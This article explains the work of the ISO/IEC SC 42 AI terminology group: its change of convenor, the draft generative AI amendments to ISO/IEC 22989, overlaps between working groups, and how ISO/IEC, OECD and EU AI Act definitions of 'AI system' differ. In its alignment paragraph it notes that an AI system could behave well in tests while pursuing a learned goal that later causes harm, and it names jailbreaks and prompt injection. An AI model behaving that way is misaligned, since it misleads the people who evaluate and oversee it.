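SC 42 appointed Marta Janczarski (Ireland) to succeed Cotton on 11 October 2024, the last day of its plenary in Versailles. Resolution 345, which misspells the surname as "Janczarki", set the term from 2025 to 2027. The resolutions of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 record no objections or abstentions. The subcommittee also thanked Cotton for convening WG 1 "from its inception through 2024".

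The parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, still lists Cotton on a page headed November 2024, when he had more than a month left in office. The page also lists Fumihiro Maruyama as convenor of WG 4, although SC 42 had already chosen successors to both men. Both names were therefore correct for that month, and the page is older than the 2025 business plan that lists Janczarski.

Janczarski already knew the group from editing ISO/IEC 42001. The editors of the group's two earlier standards stayed on, and at Versailles SC 42 reappointed Wei Wei to edit an amendment to the vocabulary and Milan Patel to edit one to ISO/IEC 23053. Janczarski's talk at the June 2023 workshop was about certification, not terminology, and SC 42's documents on the handover contain no statement by her.

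The best public evidence of WG 1's plans under her is the roadmap in SC 42's business plan. Within 12 months, WG 1 intended to map the work that supports management systems, risk, governance and terminology. Within 36 months, it would keep monitoring terms and concepts and assess whether to revise its existing standards. The roadmap lists the same assessment for five years and beyond. The planned work is mostly maintenance of what WG 1 wrote under Cotton.

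### What the generative AI amendments add

The 2022 vocabulary came out four months before ChatGPT and has no entries for "large language model" or "prompt". WG 1 began to address this in October 2023 with amendments to ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053. An amendment changes part of a published standard without replacing the edition.

At its Seoul plenary in April 2024, SC 42 gave both projects a 36-month timetable, with publication due on 26 October 2026. On WG 1's recommendation, it also supported a request to make the vocabulary amendment free, like the standard it amends. The amendments took up much of WG 1's time, and in its Versailles timetable SC 42 set aside the group's whole first day for them.

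National bodies voted on both drafts from 25 August to 17 November 2025, and European standards bodies considered them in parallel. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025) records the close of voting but not the result.

Neither amendment appears to have met the October 2026 target. The catalogue entries for ISO/IEC's vocabulary and machine learning amendments both read "Not Published" and give 17 March 2027 as the European publication date. The entries show no step after the 2025 vote, though catalogues can be out of date. The wording below therefore comes from the draft, which WG 1 may have changed in response to comments.

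The vocabulary draft has 17 new entries. Two of them define "transformer", and the other 15 define AI model, generative AI, generative AI system, probability distribution, retrieval-augmented generation system, token, attention, self-attention, foundation model, large language model, self-supervised machine learning, generative adversarial network, variational autoencoder, diffusion model and prompt.

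The draft keeps the 2022 distinction between a field and its products. "Generative AI" is research and development, while a "generative AI system" is an AI system based on techniques and models that "aim to generate new content". According to a note, new content includes new ways of expressing existing information, so a program that summarises a report qualifies even if it adds no facts.

A foundation model is an AI model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks. It does not have to generate content. The definition sets no minimum number of tasks, and the definition of a large language model sets no minimum number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). This keeps the terms usable as models grow, but two companies could disagree about whether a medium-sized model is "large".

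Some entries in the draft need more work. One defines an AI model as a model "used in an AI system", so on a strict reading, a trained model that nobody has yet built into a product is not an AI model. This could cause trouble under the EU AI Act, which has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and applies some of them before a model becomes part of any product.

The draft defines a prompt as an input that gives a generative AI system "overarching instructions" for processing the input. In everyday use, a prompt is anything a person types into a chatbot, including a question with no instructions. The draft's explanation of retrieval mentions both a "system prompt", which a developer writes, and a "user prompt". The definition fits the system prompt much better.

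The entry for "token" is also doubtful. The draft defines it as a unit that a model treats as "semantically meaningful", but language models commonly split words into fragments that mean nothing by themselves. One of the two entries for "transformer" covers any neural network that uses self-attention to estimate how the parts of a sequence relate to each other. The other requires both an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. Many chatbots run on models with only a decoder, which are transformers only under the first entry.

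The draft is more useful where it explains how a technique works. Retrieval-augmented generation, for example, gives a language model new information without retraining it. If a customer asks a shop's chatbot about refunds, the system uses the question to search the shop's documents and gives the model the relevant passage along with the question. The model then writes its answer from the passage. According to the draft, this helps reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes generate.

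The amendment also describes AI alignment as the effort to make the use and outcomes of AI systems match human values and expectations. This description concerns results, whereas AI safety researchers often use "alignment" for the goals a system has learned, because a system could behave well in tests while pursuing a goal that later leads to harm. A developer could meet the draft's description with good test results without addressing that problem. The retailer's summary of the draft by ISO/IEC (2025) lists hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection among the draft's other subjects. The last two are ways of getting a system to ignore its safeguards or instructions.

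Much less is public about the amendment to ISO/IEC 23053. The draft is five pages long, and the German institute DIN's summary of ISO/IEC's text says only that it adds generative AI. The vocabulary draft refers readers to ISO/IEC 23053 for more on self-supervised learning and generative adversarial networks.

WG 1 began planning more amendments before these were published. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2* entered the work programme on 26 October 2025, while national bodies were still voting on the first amendment. ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML) — Amendment 2* followed a day later, and neither entry lists a subject.

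### Different groups, different terms

New entries are of limited use if other groups in SC 42 define the same words differently. In *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, Filip (2024) listed "concept and terminology coordination issues" among the key problems facing his group, which writes standards on trustworthiness. The terms included explainability, interpretability, transparency, automation, and verification and validation, but Filip did not give the competing definitions.

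He did name one specific overlap, between WG 3's work on human oversight and WG 4's on human-machine teaming. In the project descriptions that SC 42 approved in Seoul, oversight is human control and monitoring of AI systems, and teaming is human interaction with machine capabilities to solve problems and complete tasks. Both descriptions fit a radiologist who uses a program to look for tumours. Guidance on oversight would treat the radiologist as the program's supervisor, while guidance on teaming could treat the two as sharing the job. A hospital that followed both might get different advice on who should check what.

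SC 42 had set up a short-term group on terminology. At Versailles, in Resolution 368, it passed that group's material to WG 1 and asked for recommendations in time for the April 2025 plenary. In the same resolution, SC 42 told WG 1 to plan an internal expert review of the ISO/IEC 22989 standard 18 months before its systematic review in 2027. In a systematic review, national bodies decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw a standard.

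The early review makes sense because countries mainly use the formal one to decide what to do with a standard. If the experts already know which entries cause problems, the countries can vote on a concrete plan. Counting back 18 months puts the experts' review between mid-2025 and mid-2026, but SC 42 has not announced a result. BSI's catalogue lists ISO/IEC's 2022 vocabulary as "Current, Under Review", which might refer to the experts' review or to the amendments.

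SC 42 also took smaller steps. It asked its committee manager to consider training project editors in terminology and to request a feature in the online drafting system that would collect the terms each standard borrows from others. It appointed two experts as contacts with JTC 1's vocabulary group. These measures may prevent more conflicts than a review every few years, since an editor can easily change a definition while a text is still in draft.

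### The taxonomy and the healthcare vocabulary

WG 1 is also writing ISO/IEC 42102, a taxonomy of the methods and capabilities of AI systems. A taxonomy gives people a consistent way to sort systems, whereas a vocabulary explains terms such as "machine learning". The taxonomy might, for instance, place a spam filter under supervised learning by method and under classification by capability.

SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on the project in April 2023. At Versailles it supported a nine-month extension over the United Kingdom's objection, which moved the planned publication to 30 April 2027. The resolutions do not include a reason for the objection. The UK objected to six resolutions that day, including a longer timetable for another standard, but it did not object to a nine-month extension for a document on verification, so it did not oppose every delay. It may have disliked either the taxonomy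 or its slow progress.

At the same plenary, SC 42 registered a preliminary project on classifying methods for natural language processing, the field that deals with text and speech. It assigned the project to a joint group with ISO's committee on language and terminology rather than to WG 1. The group's work includes clarifying the difference between tasks and methods and exploring a possible extension of the taxonomy in ISO/IEC 42102. Specialists in language technology are well placed to do this, but the joint group and WG 1 will have to keep their categories compatible.

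SC 42 made a similar choice for healthcare. In Seoul it requested a ballot on ISO/IEC 22989-2, a vocabulary for AI in healthcare, and supported Eric Sutherland of the OECD as editor. The project entered the work programme on 6 August 2024. It shares a number with WG 1's vocabulary, but a joint group with ISO's health informatics committee is writing it. ISO/IEC intends its terms and concepts for use in other standards and in communication between interested parties.

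Doctors and regulators will probably find a specialist vocabulary easier to use than a general one, but the healthcare group risks giving a general word, such as "validation", a second meaning. In machine learning, developers use validation data to compare and adjust models, while in medicine "validation" often means evidence that a test works on patients. The new part can prevent confusion if it labels the medical sense and leaves the general entry unchanged.

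SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1, is revising ISO/IEC 2382, its general vocabulary for information technology. That vocabulary includes older AI terms, so WG 1 has another set of definitions to follow. In November 2025, JTC 1 approved splitting the revision into 22 parts (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025).

### AI agents and a new edition

SC 42 has not announced a decision to write a new edition of ISO/IEC 22989 or to redefine AI agents. Its parent committee's account of the May 2026 plenary in São Paulo (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026) includes no decision on AI terminology either, and mentions SC 42 only as a partner in work on resource-efficient software. SC 42 would more likely make such a decision at its own plenaries, but there is little public record of those in 2026.

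The 2022 vocabulary already defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. A robot vacuum cleaner and a program that books flights both fit this definition. It does not distinguish them from newer agents that write software for hours, use other programs and delegate work to other agents. These abilities matter to buyers and auditors because they determine how much damage an error can do before anyone notices.

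The 2025 business plan lists work on AI agents under other groups. WG 2 planned work on managing data for agentic AI within 12 months, and WG 4 intended to identify possible projects on AI agents within 36 months. WG 1's second amendment to the vocabulary could also cover agents. If it does not, the other groups may have to write their own definitions first, and the conflicts that Filip listed could spread to this new subject.

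### Three definitions of an AI system

"AI system" is still the most legally important term, and the draft amendment leaves its 2022 definition unchanged. The OECD revised its own definition in November 2023. It now covers a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Under this definition, AI systems vary in autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses nearly the same words.

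The OECD and the EU both dropped "human-defined objectives", a phrase that ISO/IEC 22989 still contains. Their wording better fits systems that learn objectives from data, because it does not require a person to have written the objective down. It also clearly covers systems that pursue goals their developers never intended, which the ISO/IEC definition, read strictly, excludes.

The biggest difference is that the Act's definition uses the word "infers", while the ISO/IEC definition requires a system to generate outputs but not to infer anything. In guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission treated inference as the feature that separates AI from simpler software. It counted machine learning and systems that reason from knowledge encoded by people as AI, but excluded basic data processing, classical heuristics such as those in some chess programs, and simple predictions based on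 an average. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which ultimately decide what the Act means.

Suppose a bank uses a program with three hand-written rules to reject loan applications, an email company trains a spam filter on labelled messages, and a shop runs a chatbot built on a large language model.

| Product | ISO/IEC 22989 | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan program with three hand-written rules | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
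| Spam filter trained on labelled email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot built on a large language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The loan program is an AI system under ISO/IEC 22989 because people engineered it to make decisions for a purpose they chose. Under the OECD text, it is one only if applying a fixed rule counts as inferring how to generate an output. The AI Act is clearer because one of its recitals excludes systems that automatically carry out operations using rules defined solely by people.

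Even so, a program with hand-written rules can fall under the Act. The Commission's guidelines include expert systems that draw conclusions from the encoded knowledge of specialists, such as early programs for medical diagnosis, and people wrote those rules too. An expert system is supposed to reason from its rules, while the loan program only executes them. But a long program that applies one rule to the result of another does something very similar to reasoning, and the guidelines offer no precise test for distinguishing the two.

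The trained spam filter is an easier case, and the Commission uses one as an example of supervised learning. Its outputs influence a virtual environment by moving messages between folders. A filter that only blocks addresses on a fixed list would probably fall outside the Act, although it would still meet the ISO/IEC definition. Very simple trained filters may also fall outside the Act, because a filter can learn by counting how often each word occurs in spam, and the guidelines do not explain how this differs from the basic statistical methods they exclude.

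The chatbot meets all three definitions because it infers from a customer's message what text to produce, and the shop gave it a purpose. An older chatbot that matches keywords to prepared answers would be in the same position as the loan program. Product names such as "chatbot" and "spam filter" therefore don't settle whether the law applies, so a company has to know how its product works.

The comparison is harder still because the AI Act and ISO/IEC 22989 define autonomy differently. In the Act, autonomy means some independence from human involvement and comes in degrees, so all three products have it to some extent. The standard's definition is much narrower and requires a system to be able to change its own goal or domain of use, which none of the three can do. An engineer who used the standard to interpret the Act could wrongly conclude that the Act covers hardly any existing products.

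### One definition or several

With a shared definition, companies would not have to classify the same product several times, and auditors in different countries could rely on each other's work more easily. Europe has a particular reason to want one, because it adopted ISO/IEC 22989 as a European standard in 2023. A European company can therefore follow an official vocabulary that defines its main term differently from European law. The AI Act calls for close alignment with the work of international organisations, but on this term the EU aligned with the OECD rather than with ISO and IEC.

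Legislators have good reason to keep legal definitions separate from those in the standards. A broad definition does little harm in a voluntary vocabulary, but in a law it helps determine who has duties and who can be fined. If the AI Act automatically followed the latest edition of ISO/IEC 22989, national standards bodies could change the reach of European law by voting on a vocabulary, after discussions that the public cannot follow.

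A law can reduce the harm of a broad definition by limiting its duties in other ways. The AI Act imposes no obligations for most AI systems, so a company that is unsure whether its spam filter counts as AI has little at stake. But assessing people's creditworthiness, as the loan program does, is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the meaning of "infers" can decide whether the Act imposes extensive requirements on a bank or none.

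Identical wording would not remove this problem. The OECD and EU definitions are almost the same, yet the Commission had to publish guidelines on how to apply the European one, and a regulator in another country could read the same words differently. WG 1 could help more by publishing a comparison that applies each definition to the same products. It could also adopt the OECD's wording on objectives, which is clearer than its own, and leave the limits to each law. Unless the second amendment addresses the question, WG 1's next clear opportunity is the systematic review in 2027, the last year of Janczarski's current term.
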